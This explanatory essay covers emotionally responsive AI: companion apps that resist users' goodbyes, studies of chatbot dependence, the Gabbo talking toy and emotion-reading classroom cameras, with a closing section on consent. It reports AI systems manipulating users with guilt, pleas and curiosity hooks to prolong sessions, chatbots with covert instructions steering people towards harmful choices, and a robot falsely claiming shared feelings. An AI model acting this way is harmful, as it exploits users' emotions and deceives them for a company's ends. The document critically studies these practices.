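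The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation. Jessie's plain farewell wished the user a peaceful day, which closes a conversation, while the manipulative tactics invited a response. A harmless question, such as whether to save the chat, might also have kept people for a while, but the researchers didn't test one. The participants were saying goodbye because the study required it, and people who had to be somewhere else would be harder to delay.

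Participants then rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out line. For every tactic, anger helped explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which fits people typing a quick protest and leaving. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself because they depend on statistical links between people's ratings and their behaviour.

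The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, and one person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to talk again after eight that evening.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out line worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale, but expected enjoyment stayed at about 57, the same as after a plain farewell. Each experiment lasted one session, so they can't show how such lines affect someone who has talked to the same companion for weeks or months.

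### What the company risks

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a brief exchange from a fictional app and rated their reactions from 0 to 100. Their intention to stop using such an app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 60 after pressure to answer, 70 after the plea that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 74 after restraint. The plea and the restraint also made people more likely to say the company deserved a lawsuit. The fear-of-missing-out line led to an average intention of 43 and did not significantly raise any of the measured risks.

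The line that kept people longest therefore carried no detectable penalty for the company. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, a podcast report, De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting this tactic. In the experiment, however, participants rated the line as more manipulative than a neutral reply. They seem to have noticed something but not minded enough to punish the company. They were also reading someone else's conversation, and the tactic may be harder to notice in one's own.

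Stated intentions are only a rough guide to whether people would cancel. After the first experiment, though, one participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and compared it to abusive former partners. Neither the paper nor Karpas's report includes a reply from the companies.

### What a camera could add

Users type a goodbye after they have decided to leave. A camera might detect hesitation earlier, when a user keeps glancing away or stops smiling, and the app could appeal to them to stay before they decide.

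A camera could also reveal a low mood that the user hasn't mentioned. *Sympatheia* (2026) presents a voice assistant that adapts to emotion, and includes a test in which ten people spoke neutral words and showed the emotion mainly on their faces. The assistant is meant to respond supportively, but a companion app could use the same signal to wait for an evening when the user looks low before pleading with them not to leave.

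The third addition is feedback. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, points out that a manipulator would want to recognise a person's emotions before and after an attempt, to check that it had worked. Marketing researchers already film people's faces while they watch advertisements. *Do Facial Expressions Predict Ad Sharing?* (2019) describes the method as attractive because it is unobtrusive and doesn't require viewers to reflect on their feelings. A companion app could try several appeals on the same person over many evenings and keep using the one that works.

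The poor accuracy of face reading limits these uses but doesn't prevent them. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 users say goodbye and 300 of them are lonely. A plea keeps 40% of the lonely users and 10% of the others in the chat, while a curiosity line keeps 25% of both groups. Sending everyone the curiosity line would keep 250 people. Now suppose the app sends the plea to users whom a camera system labels lonely, and the curiosity line to the rest. If the system labels 70% of each group correctly, the app still keeps 250, so the camera adds nothing. If it labels 80% correctly, the app keeps 265.

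The company wouldn't need to know how accurate the system was, because it could compare the two policies by counting how many users stayed. A tutor that tells a student "you look sad" has to be right about that student, but an app designed only to lengthen sessions just has to guess right slightly more often with the camera than without it. The people it misreads still receive the plea to stay.

### Using a mood to change a decision

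Experiments that used people's emotions to influence them have had mixed results. Keskin, Çakan and Aydoğan (2025), in *An Adaptive Emotion-Aware Strategy for Human-Agent Negotiation*, did use faces. Their robot bargained with 28 people over how to divide a set of goods. While each person considered an offer, a camera system scored their expression, with happiness counting as positive and sadness and anger as negative. The score then changed how much the robot tried to get for itself:

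new target = value of last offer + A² × E − (1 − A²) × C

E is the score for the face, and C is an adjustment for the person's recent concessions. A measures how closely the person's bargaining moves follow the robot's, which is meant to protect the robot against people who fake displeasure. Suppose the robot's last offer was worth 0.70 to it, A is 0.8, and the person has made no concessions. The target rises to 0.764 if the person looks pleased (E = 0.1) and falls to 0.636 if they look displeased (E = −0.1). The software then adjusts for the time left. Looking pleased therefore makes the robot demand more, even if the person is smiling out of politeness or frustration.

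The robot got better deals for itself in less time than a version without these features. The combined result for both sides also improved, and people were no less satisfied. But the robot also tracked people's bargaining patterns and adjusted its strategy to them, so the experiment can't show how much the face readings contributed.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich got people to help a robot more by having it ask how they felt and say that it felt the same. People labelled 65% more pictures for the robot when it adapted to their mood, according to ISPR's *Robot mirrors our emotions to be more social*, which reports a result from Gonsior, Sosnowski and colleagues' *An Emotional Adaption Approach to increase Helpfulness towards a Robot*. In a follow-up with 84 people, *Increasing Helpfulness towards a Robot by Emotional Adaption to the User*, Kühnlenz, Sosnowski and colleagues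 found that the spoken "me too" by itself made people more helpful, even though it was false because the robot had no mood. People reported their own moods in that study, and the team planned to add automatic recognition later.

An Italian experiment found almost no persuasive effect. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025), a robot talked to 42 students about sleep and caffeine. For one group, software inferred an emotion from a transcript of each answer, and the robot chose the matching version of its next line from eight options. The other group heard neutral lines. The researchers analysed 34 conversations after excluding some with technical faults and three in which the robot had misread too many emotions.

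Students' opinions changed about as much in both groups. The paper reports one significant change, greater agreement that moderate caffeine helps performance, but gives a p-value of 0.158, which is not significant by the usual standard. Students found the emotionally matched robot more empathic and trustworthy, but its eyes also lit up in different colours while the other robot's stayed dark, so its words may not be the only reason. Trust might matter more over many conversations than in a single one of 15 to 20 minutes.

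A chatbot with a hidden goal can influence people's choices without any emotion sensing. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss imaginary choices about money or personal conflicts with a text chatbot. Some of the chatbots had covert instructions to steer people towards a harmful option. In the personal scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 42% of cases with these chatbots and 13% with a neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60% of cases, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral chatbot (the paper gives both numbers). Adding a list of psychological tactics to the covert instructions made little difference.

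If a text chatbot with a hidden goal can already do this, a camera may add only a little. It is reasonable to infer that a camera would make companion apps more manipulative, but none of these experiments used face reading to keep someone in a conversation or to time a sales pitch for when they felt low.

### Telling help from manipulation

Farina separates influence from manipulation with two examples. In the first, you tell a friend that you would like to run more but dislike running alone, and the friend later invites you for a run. The invitation influences you, but you know the reason for it, and it serves your own goal. In the second, Iago's lies make Othello jealous while hiding Iago's real reasons. On Farina's account, manipulation doesn't require a plan, because carelessness can cause the same kind of harm. A company that trains a chatbot for long sessions and never checks how it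 achieves them could therefore be manipulating users even if nobody wrote the pleas.

Hidden reasons alone don't settle the matter, since people also hide their reasons when they plan a surprise party. Four questions together work better:

- Whose goal does the influence serve?
- Does the user know about it and the reason for it?
- Would it still work if the system stated that reason?
- Does it exploit a moment when the user is weak?

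| | A tutor that slows down for a confused student | A companion that pleads | An advertiser that targets sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The student's | The company's | The advertiser's |
| User's knowledge | Depends on whether the tutor explains the camera | The user sees the plea but not its purpose | The user sees the advertisement but not why it appeared |
| If the system states its reason | It still works | It probably fails | It probably fails |
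| Weak moment | The tutor responds to confusion in order to end it | The plea exploits politeness and guilt | The sadness is the reason for the timing |

The tutor passes only while its goal is to help the student learn. If the company charged by the minute and slowed the lesson to earn more, the same behaviour would fail the first question. The tutor should also mention the camera, because people may not notice the adaptation, as with Aura's users.

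The third question is about the reason for the influence, which a reminder that the user is talking to a machine doesn't explain. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, tells Karpas that nearly all users already know they are talking to a machine and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues likewise note in *Feeling Machines* (2025) that fully aware users still form deep attachments. Yet Karpas reports that most US state chatbot bills focus on transparency or such reminders.

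A more useful disclosure would be "I have nothing in particular to tell you, but people who hear this line stay longer". That would probably stop the appeal to curiosity from working. This is a prediction, because nobody in the farewell study received such an explanation, but it would be easy to test. The same question, whether disclosure removes the effect, applies to the robot in an earlier experiment that was told to evoke an emotion without naming it.

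Responding to someone at a weak moment is not wrong in itself. If a user's goodbye suggests that they may harm themselves, a companion app should try to keep them talking until they can reach a person who can help. This delay serves the user, and the app can openly explain it. The advertiser's case is also less simple than the table suggests, because a grieving person might be glad to see a notice for a bereavement group. That notice should still be welcome when the reason for showing it is printed beside it.

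Users' own impressions can't replace these questions. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, between 76% and 87% of people found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the personal scenarios, fewer than 10% mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

### Payment for time

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. De Freitas and colleagues argue that these all give companies a reason to prolong conversations. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to consider more than profit, and it sold no premium extras at the time of the study. But one app is too little evidence that the incentive explains the difference, and the other five fit the explanation only loosely. Chai carried advertisements but had the lowest rate of manipulation of the five, less than half that of Replika, which carried none.

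The incentive's effect also depends on what a company measures. If it tracks only session length, the line about grabbing the user's arm looks like a success. If it also tracks cancellations, it has a reason to drop that line and keep the appeal to curiosity, which held people longer and did not make them want to leave the app. Market pressure may therefore remove the crudest tactics and leave those users tolerate. De Freitas suggests to Karpas that regulators may want to define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable.

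Advertising adds another incentive, because companies can use conversations to choose which advertisements to show. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the advertisements and posts they see. It said it would not use certain topics, including health, religion and politics, to target advertisements. A rule about topics doesn't clearly cover a low mood that software infers from the face or writing of someone who has never mentioned their health.

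## Dependence in a four-week chatbot trial, and young children with a talking toy

The experiments on goodbyes each lasted a single session, too short to show whether people come to depend on a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The team came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Participants typed or talked to the chatbot, and the trial did not involve reading their faces.

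### A month with ChatGPT

The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. These combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each. The trial produced more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

| Outcome | Effect of the assigned mode or conversation type | People who chose to use the chatbot more |
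|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | None detected | Lonelier |
| Time with other people | None detected | Less |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | None detected | More |
| Problematic use | None detected | More |

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that the voice chatbots seemed at first to ease loneliness, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. The revised abstract reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions, so anyone who cites the trial as evidence that voice helps is relying on the older analysis.

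The middle column of the table is the randomised part of the trial. Participants were assigned the engaging voice at random, so a difference between the groups would have been good evidence that the voice caused it. The trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a small one. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether a month of ChatGPT is better or worse for people than a month without it.

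The trial did not randomly assign people to use the chatbot heavily, so the right-hand column shows only a correlation, which can be misleading. In an invented example, 1,000 people join a trial, and 200 of them go through a break-up or an illness that leaves them lonely at the end of the month. The chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness, but half of those 200 use it heavily, compared with a tenth of the others.

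| | Heavy use | Light use |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely at the end | 100 | 100 |
| Not lonely at the end | 80 | 720 |

At the end of the month, 56% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 12% of light users, even though the chatbot had no effect on loneliness. Measuring everyone's loneliness at the start would not account for this gap, because the trouble began after that.

Loneliness and chatbot use may also increase each other. 404 Media describes a study that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. Higher chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted more chatbot use. Both effects were small and similar in size. Following people over time helps show which came first, but something else, such as losing a job, could still cause both.

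Fang and colleagues also found more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it. This might help to identify people at risk, but the finding is also correlational. OpenAI's parallel analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, combined with user surveys, has the same weakness despite its size, because it didn't assign users to different conditions.

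### Turning up the warmth

A later trial varied how hard the chatbot tried to befriend people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used Llama-3.1-70B, a text model from 2024. While such a model writes, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a second list, v, that shifts this state towards relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. They then added a multiple of it:

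new state = old state + λ × v

The trial used five versions of the model, with λ values from −1 to 1. The model was cold and formal at λ = −1, behaved as usual at λ = 0, and was at its warmest at λ = 1. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and to either emotional topics or UK policy. Each person was to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

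The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, in points on 100-point scales.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it, first session | +11 |
| How engaging people found it, twentieth session | +4 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 |

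The warm versions lost most of their extra appeal over the month but still left people more attached. People in every group felt less understood as the weeks passed, and the decline was slightly faster with the warm versions. Sadness at parting rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups did not discernibly differ in emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection).

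Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign that dependence is forming. The figure covers all five versions of the chatbot, including the coldest, and is close to what chance would produce. The researchers sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and their wanting went up or down, and each group would hold about 25% if both had moved at random.

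The comparison between versions is sounder, and it is the best causal evidence here that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become. Roughly 25% of people given a warm version showed this pattern, compared with 21% of those given a cold one, a difference of one person in every 23. The difference was one person in every 11 when the warm version discussed emotional topics and the cold version discussed policy.

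The four-week trial provides evidence about attachment rather than full dependence. Its schedule allowed only one short conversation a day, so participants could not talk with the chatbot for hours into the night.

In both trials, the chatbot's style made no detectable difference to loneliness within a month. Kirk and colleagues found effects on attachment, but Fang and colleagues did not. These results don't really conflict, because Kirk's trial was twice as large and changed the chatbot's friendliness directly, while Fang's changed the voice and the topic. In Kirk's trial, the effect on attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.28, so these findings apply to ordinary assistants as well as to apps sold as companions.

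### Relief in the evening, no change after a month

De Freitas and colleagues, who ran the experiments on goodbyes, found in separate work that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, a companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that a version of Replika running on the older model GPT-3 also relieved loneliness.

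Longer trials that compared a chatbot with another activity have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial of 296 first-semester university students. Each day they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to use Replika or do an activity without a chatbot for three weeks. On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to their social health or relationships.

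These results can be reconciled because they measure different things. Suppose someone's loneliness is 60 out of 100 each evening, falls to 50 during a chat and is back at 60 by the next evening. Measuring it before and after each chat would show a ten-point drop every day, while a survey at the start and end of the month would show no change.

Now suppose this person starts skipping a weekly dinner with a friend, and the evening level gradually rises to 63. Each chat still brings ten points of relief, and the person now has more reason to want it. Dependence can therefore grow even when the relief is real every time. Part of this sequence appeared in Kirk's trial. People's mood was better after talking to the warm versions, but that benefit shrank over the month, and their health was no better at the end. The trial did not find that people became lonelier.

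The effect of using a chatbot also depends on what it replaces. For a student in a hall of residence, an hour with a chatbot may replace an hour with someone who could become a friend. A housebound person awake at night may have nobody to text, so the fair comparison is with being alone. People like that could benefit even if the average results in these trials don't show it.

The longest of the studies on companion apps looked for displacement over a year. For *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months. By then 108 of the 439 had stopped using the app. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two links gives the size of the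 whole path:

−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02

Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation (a common unit of how much people differ) more intensive would be expected to have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this path, which is a very small difference. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the second survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Unhappy people who withdraw from their friends and then turn to a chatbot would produce much the same results. Engagement at the start of the year also had no significant direct link with wellbeing at the end. The study is consistent with displacement, but it is weak evidence for it.

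### Fourteen children and Gabbo

Three-year-olds can't fill in a loneliness questionnaire, so research on them has to begin with observation. *AI in the Early Years*, a year-long project at the University of Cambridge, observed young children with a toy called Gabbo, made by Curio Interactive, and published its first report in March 2026. Gabbo is a soft toy without a screen (Dezeen, 2026). Restin (2026), in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, compares it to a blue Game Boy with legs. It uses a language model from OpenAI to hold spoken conversations, and it responds to what it hears, not to the child's face.

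The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 children, aged three to five, playing with Gabbo at children's centres in London. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the child talk. They also surveyed early-years educators and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. The project focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage. Observing 14 children with one toy can show what kinds of problems occur, but not how often they occur.

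Spichak (2026) reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that the Cambridge team found only seven relevant earlier studies, all published between 2019 and 2022, before toys like this became common.

One five-year-old who was cuddling the toy told it "I love you". Gabbo replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided", and asked how the child would like to proceed. Restin attributes this to a filter meant to keep the language model suitable for children. A filter that reacts to talk of love might make sense in an app for teenagers, but here it led the toy to answer a small child's affection with language close to that of a legal notice.

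When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going", then asked what to talk about next. The toy may have registered the words as a question about whether it was sad, though this is a guess. The failure began with speech recognition, before the toy had to interpret the child's emotion. The child could not have known that, and the researchers note that the reply may have signalled that the sadness was unimportant.

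Gabbo also had trouble with ordinary conversation. Children couldn't interrupt it because it didn't listen while it was talking, and it cut in when they paused for a second. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. Several children became visibly frustrated.

Pretend play went badly too. When a three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. When the same child tried to put it to bed, it said it never got tired. But it could join in a pretend spaceship launch. Gabbo said "Three", the child said "Two, one", and Gabbo finished with "Blast off!" A countdown follows a script that appears many times in language models' training data, whereas the child had just made up the present.

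The researchers want toys to be better at pretending, but they also worry about toys that pretend to be a child's friend. These positions are compatible, because a toy could yawn when a child tucks it in without ever claiming to love the child back. The child starts the bedtime game and can end it, but may take a toy's claim of friendship as fact, at an age when children are only beginning to learn what friendship is.

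The children's attachment to Gabbo is harder to judge. Some hugged and kissed the toy and told it they loved it, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, stressed that this might simply be vivid imagination; children also kiss teddy bears. Other children disliked being misunderstood and didn't enjoy playing with Gabbo.

### What staff and parents hoped for

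Most of the parents and educators thought such toys could help children develop communication skills, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." The preprint *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports similarly mixed views among people who work in early-years settings. They saw a possible role for the toys in language learning but feared for children's privacy and safety, and did not think a toy should act as a friend.

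It is reasonable to hope that a talking toy will help children learn language, but this is untested, because the Cambridge researchers didn't measure whether any child learned a word. A toy that answers at length gives a child more speech to hear, but if it interrupts after a one-second pause, it might make talking harder for a hesitant speaker. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who studies how talk affects young children's development, tells Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier with a social robot, but still need to learn to read in front of people.

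### Comforted by nobody

Goodacre's main worry is that a sad child will tell the toy instead of an adult, and the toy will mishear or change the subject. The child then gets no comfort from the toy, or from the adult, who doesn't know the child is sad. The toy's failure would matter much less if the child then went to find a parent.

The study recorded a toy responding badly to sadness, at a centre with adults around, but it did not observe that whole chain. It is still unknown whether children at home would tell a toy things they would otherwise have told a parent. Researchers could ask families to keep diaries for a few weeks with and without the toy, which would at least show whether children bring fewer troubles to their parents.

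Children also tell secrets to ordinary teddy bears, which offer no help either, but a bear can't dismiss the child or invite more secrets because it doesn't answer. A parent in the room may overhear what a child tells either toy, so the report's advice to keep AI toys in shared family spaces makes sense. Following it would also help with Gabbo's mistakes, since an adult who hears "I'm a happy little bot" can ask the child what is wrong.

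The researchers also advise parents to research a toy before buying it, play with it alongside the child and talk about what it says. They want manufacturers to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before a launch, and to provide clearer privacy policies and safety labels. In *Calls for safety standards in AI toys*, The Childhood Trust, the charity that commissioned the research, also calls on regulators to limit toys' ability to affirm friendship with young children, and on language model providers to supply their models only to toymakers who can show ethical design.

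Limiting claims of friendship is the most useful of these measures, because it addresses the first step in the chain and doesn't depend on the toy understanding anything. Goodacre suggests to Spichak that packaging carry something like a nutrition label, naming the language model and its guardrails. Labels would do less, because a parent who reads the model's name still won't know what the toy does when a child is sad.

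Shops and lawmakers have begun to act, mostly for other reasons. After campaigners found that some AI toys produced sexual material or told children where to find knives, large retailers withdrew two toys, and California prepared to pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January (*Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?*, toynews-online.biz, 2026). *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported on 3 December that Amazon was removing many more and introducing safety checks. Gabbo's replies contained nothing forbidden, so a check for forbidden topics would not catch them.

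### If the toy could see

Neither the ChatGPT trial nor the Gabbo study involved reading faces, so any conclusion about cameras here is an inference. For adults, the inference is fairly modest, because Kirk's chatbot made people more attached through its manner alone, without sensing anything. A camera could let a chatbot express warmth only when someone looks unhappy, which might strengthen the attachment, but none of these trials tested this. The engaging voice in Fang's trial made no detectable difference to dependence, which is a reason not to assume that every added channel increases it.

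A camera might have helped Gabbo most with problems unrelated to emotion. It could show whose lips were moving, so that the toy didn't confuse parent and child or interrupt a child who was still working on a sentence. It could also show two cupped hands holding out an imaginary present. When Gabbo misheard "I'm sad", a drooping mouth could have been a reason to ask the child to repeat it. But that clue would be unreliable, because the software behind Feng's tutor agreed poorly with a human expert's coding of some facial movements, including the downturned mouth, even in adults.

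Misreadings could do more harm to a child than to an adult. A three-year-old who is told "you look angry" while concentrating may believe it, since the child is still learning what "angry" means, while an adult can dismiss it. The software may also read young children less accurately, as models trained mostly on other ages did with older people. A toymaker would have to test this with children.

Accurate emotion reading also carries risks. A toy that always detected sadness would give a child more reason to confide in it than Gabbo does, and less reason to look for a parent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the toy responds. If it suggests telling a grown-up, the child gets help from a person, and a false alarm does little harm. If it offers comfort and keeps the conversation going, better sensing could worsen the problem that worries Goodacre. Reading the child's face would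 also require a camera in the home, which raises questions about data and parental consent.

At least one toy, a $1,500 robot called Moxie, did collect data on children's expressions. Its maker, Embodied, promised that it would help children manage their emotions. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*, video stayed on the robot, where software turned it into "Facial Expression Datapoints" and deleted the originals. GZERO Media's *New AI toys spark privacy concerns for kids* reports that the company kept the expression data. Deleting the video is worthwhile, but a record of a child's expressions can be as private as the pictures. Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was closing, and because the robot relied on the company's servers, children who were attached to it faced losing it.

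It is less clear whether Miko 3, another robot with a camera, reads children's emotions. The retailer Mumzworld advertises that it "identifies, recollects, and remembers the child's moods", without explaining how. Gadget Review's *AI Toys Are Teaching Kids About Sex and Chinese Politics* states that the privacy policy allows the company to keep face data and "emotional states" for three years. Miko states that it stores no facial recognition data, and a company executive quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) says that facial recognition is optional, that images never leave the robot and that parents can close a shutter over the camera. These assurances don't settle the question, because facial recognition usually means identifying a person, and a robot could store no such data but still record moods inferred from the child's face, voice or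 words.

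## Cameras that read pupils' faces, and what consent would require

Pupils can't block a camera on the classroom wall the way parents can close the shutter on a toy's camera. Reuters' *AI cameras in Chinese school detect sleepy students* (2018) described a system at Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, in eastern China, that captured pupils' expressions and movements to check that they were paying attention. The system did not talk to the pupils, so it was not an emotionally responsive system like the tutors with cameras, but a tutor with a webcam raises most of the same questions about consent.

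### A score on the classroom wall

The fullest account is Sixth Tone's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019). Software from the surveillance company Hikvision sorted pupils' behaviour into six categories: reading, writing, listening, standing up, raising a hand and lying on the desk. It also labelled their faces as neutral, happy, sad, disappointed, angry, scared or surprised. Thubron's *Chinese school using facial recognition to analyze students' emotions* gives a slightly different list of emotions that includes confusion and disgust. According to both accounts, the software scanned pupils every 30 seconds, or 80 times in a 40-minute lesson.

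The software scored each pupil from these readings and displayed the scores on a classroom screen. A larger screen in the hallway compared the attention levels of whole classes. If a pupil seemed too sleepy or inattentive, the system prompted the teacher to admonish them, according to Radio Free Asia's *High School Students in Eastern China to Get Facial Monitoring in Class*. The school could also use the data to evaluate its teachers.

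One pupil told Sixth Tone that he and his classmates no longer dared to nap or even yawn. They spent lessons trying to stay awake, then slept on their desks during breaks. The system may have made pupils look attentive more than it helped them pay attention. Because pupils held back their yawns, teachers also lost a useful sign that the class was exhausted.

Neither of Sixth Tone's lists included yawning. If each scan captured a single instant, a five-second yawn would also have had only about a one-in-six chance of being caught. The pupils were afraid anyway because they couldn't tell what the camera had detected. Hu Lin, a law professor interviewed by Sixth Tone, compares this to the panopticon, a prison where inmates behave as if a guard is always watching because they never know when one is. A camera can have this effect even if its software reads faces badly.

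The school's principal had likened the system to a teaching assistant. After criticism in China and abroad, the vice-principal told Sixth Tone that the school had updated the system, which would no longer evaluate facial expressions and would lower a pupil's score only for lying on the desk. The school declined the reporter's request to visit, so this account of the change comes only from the school.

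Pupils in Hangzhou knew about the cameras, but Sixth Tone found that teachers at Niulanshan First Secondary School had sent pupils to have their faces photographed from several angles without explaining why. The school used a rival system that checked pupils' behaviour once a second, or 2,400 times a lesson. One teacher said the school would inform parents "when it's time to do so", because it wanted to avoid obstruction from them and their children. A manager at Hanwang Education, which made the system, had said that schools wouldn't use it without pupils' consent, but a technician there said the company could only suggest that schools ask.

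### Whether asking would have been enough

Neither school asked for consent, but a signed form alone would not have been enough. To give valid consent, people must be told what will happen and understand it. They must also have a real choice, and be able to decide separately about each use of their data and withdraw later without penalty.

A change of mind by the mother of one Niulanshan pupil shows how much the information matters. When her son asked whether the school should use the system, she said yes, because she hoped it would keep a better eye on the pupils. He then showed her a photograph of a classroom in which the software had drawn a coloured rectangle around each child's face, and she said "No way" and told him it looked like a prison.

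People's survey answers also depend on the details. Andrew McStay of Bangor University surveyed about 2,000 British adults in 2015 about emotion detection in consumer settings such as advertising. Roughly half objected to it in any form. About three in ten would accept it if it did not identify them, and fewer than one in ten would accept it if it did. The survey did not concern schools, where the system usually has to identify pupils to be useful to a teacher. Still, the results suggest that asking parents "Are you happy for the school to use AI cameras?" would reveal little about what they accept.

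Informing pupils is easier than making sure they understand. They know roughly what a photograph of them shows, but not what software will conclude from 80 photographs a lesson. They can't predict its conclusions because some expressions are involuntary. A pupil who agrees to a camera can decide to sit up straight but may not notice that their brows have drawn together. The conclusion may also concern something that happened at home. The pupil has also agreed to false records as well as true ones, since the software can be wrong, as it was for the people whose concentration looked like disgust.

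A real choice is the hardest condition for a school to meet. Hu points out that schools can evaluate, punish and expel pupils, and that parents won't risk their child's future by opposing them. A pupil who refuses in front of the class also draws attention to themselves. A school could reduce the pressure by having someone who doesn't grade the pupils collect their answers privately, but it would still have to make sure that no one in the classroom could tell who had refused.

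A camera that covers the whole room makes this nearly impossible. Suppose each pupil in a class of 30 has a 95% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is:

0.95³⁰ = 0.21

About four classes in five would contain at least one pupil who refused. The school could set the software to ignore those pupils, but the software would first have to find and recognise their faces. The school could instead seat them outside the camera's view, but that would show everyone who had refused. A webcam on each pupil's own laptop avoids most of this problem if the software discards images of classmates in the background without analysing them.

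A parent's agreement can't replace the child's. Parents may favour monitoring because their child objects to it, as the Niulanshan mother did at first. Young children can't judge how long a company should keep their data, so a parent has to decide that, but even a six-year-old can say that they don't want a camera watching their face. A sensible rule would require both the parent and the child to agree.

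Each use of face scanning also needs separate consent. At Hangzhou No. 11, pupils could scan their faces to pay for lunch, borrow library books and buy water from a vending machine. Someone who likes paying this way has not agreed to be scored on their behaviour in class. If a pupil later withdraws consent, switching off the camera does not undo the effects of earlier readings. One pupil at Niulanshan feared that his score would affect his chances of getting into the school he wanted. If a teacher has already used the readings in a report, the pupil must be able to have them removed from it.

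### A request for a tutor with a webcam

Suppose a school offers 13-year-olds a mathematics tutor like the one Feng and colleagues built, which receives a description of the student's facial movements in words. The request to the pupil might begin like this:

> This tutor can use your camera to guess whether you are confused. It looks at how your eyebrows, eyes and mouth move, including movements you don't mean to make. Its guesses can be wrong, and nobody has yet tested whether they help people your age to learn. You can say no, or turn the camera off at any time. You will get the same lessons either way, and your choice won't affect your marks.

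The admission about testing may discourage some people from consenting, but leaving it out would suggest a benefit that Feng's experiment could not show, because it used a simulated student. The rest of the request should list each use separately, each with a box left empty for the pupil to tick.

| Use | What the request must state | What must still work after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the explanation during the lesson | Which movements the software reads, how often, and what the tutor does differently | All lessons and hints, plus a button for "I'm lost" |
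| Showing readings to the teacher | Whether the teacher sees named pupils or only the class, and what the teacher may do with the readings | Help from the teacher, and a dashboard that doesn't reveal who refused |
| Keeping readings after the lesson | What the company keeps, where, for how long, and how to delete it | Changes to the explanation during the lesson |
| Training the software | What leaves the laptop, and whether the company can later remove the pupil's contribution | Everything else |

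Whether pupils consent freely depends on what they lose by refusing. If the tutor gives better hints only to pupils with the camera on, those who refuse get worse teaching. An "I'm lost" button lets them ask for a simpler explanation without the camera. It may also be more accurate than the camera, because pupils report their confusion directly.

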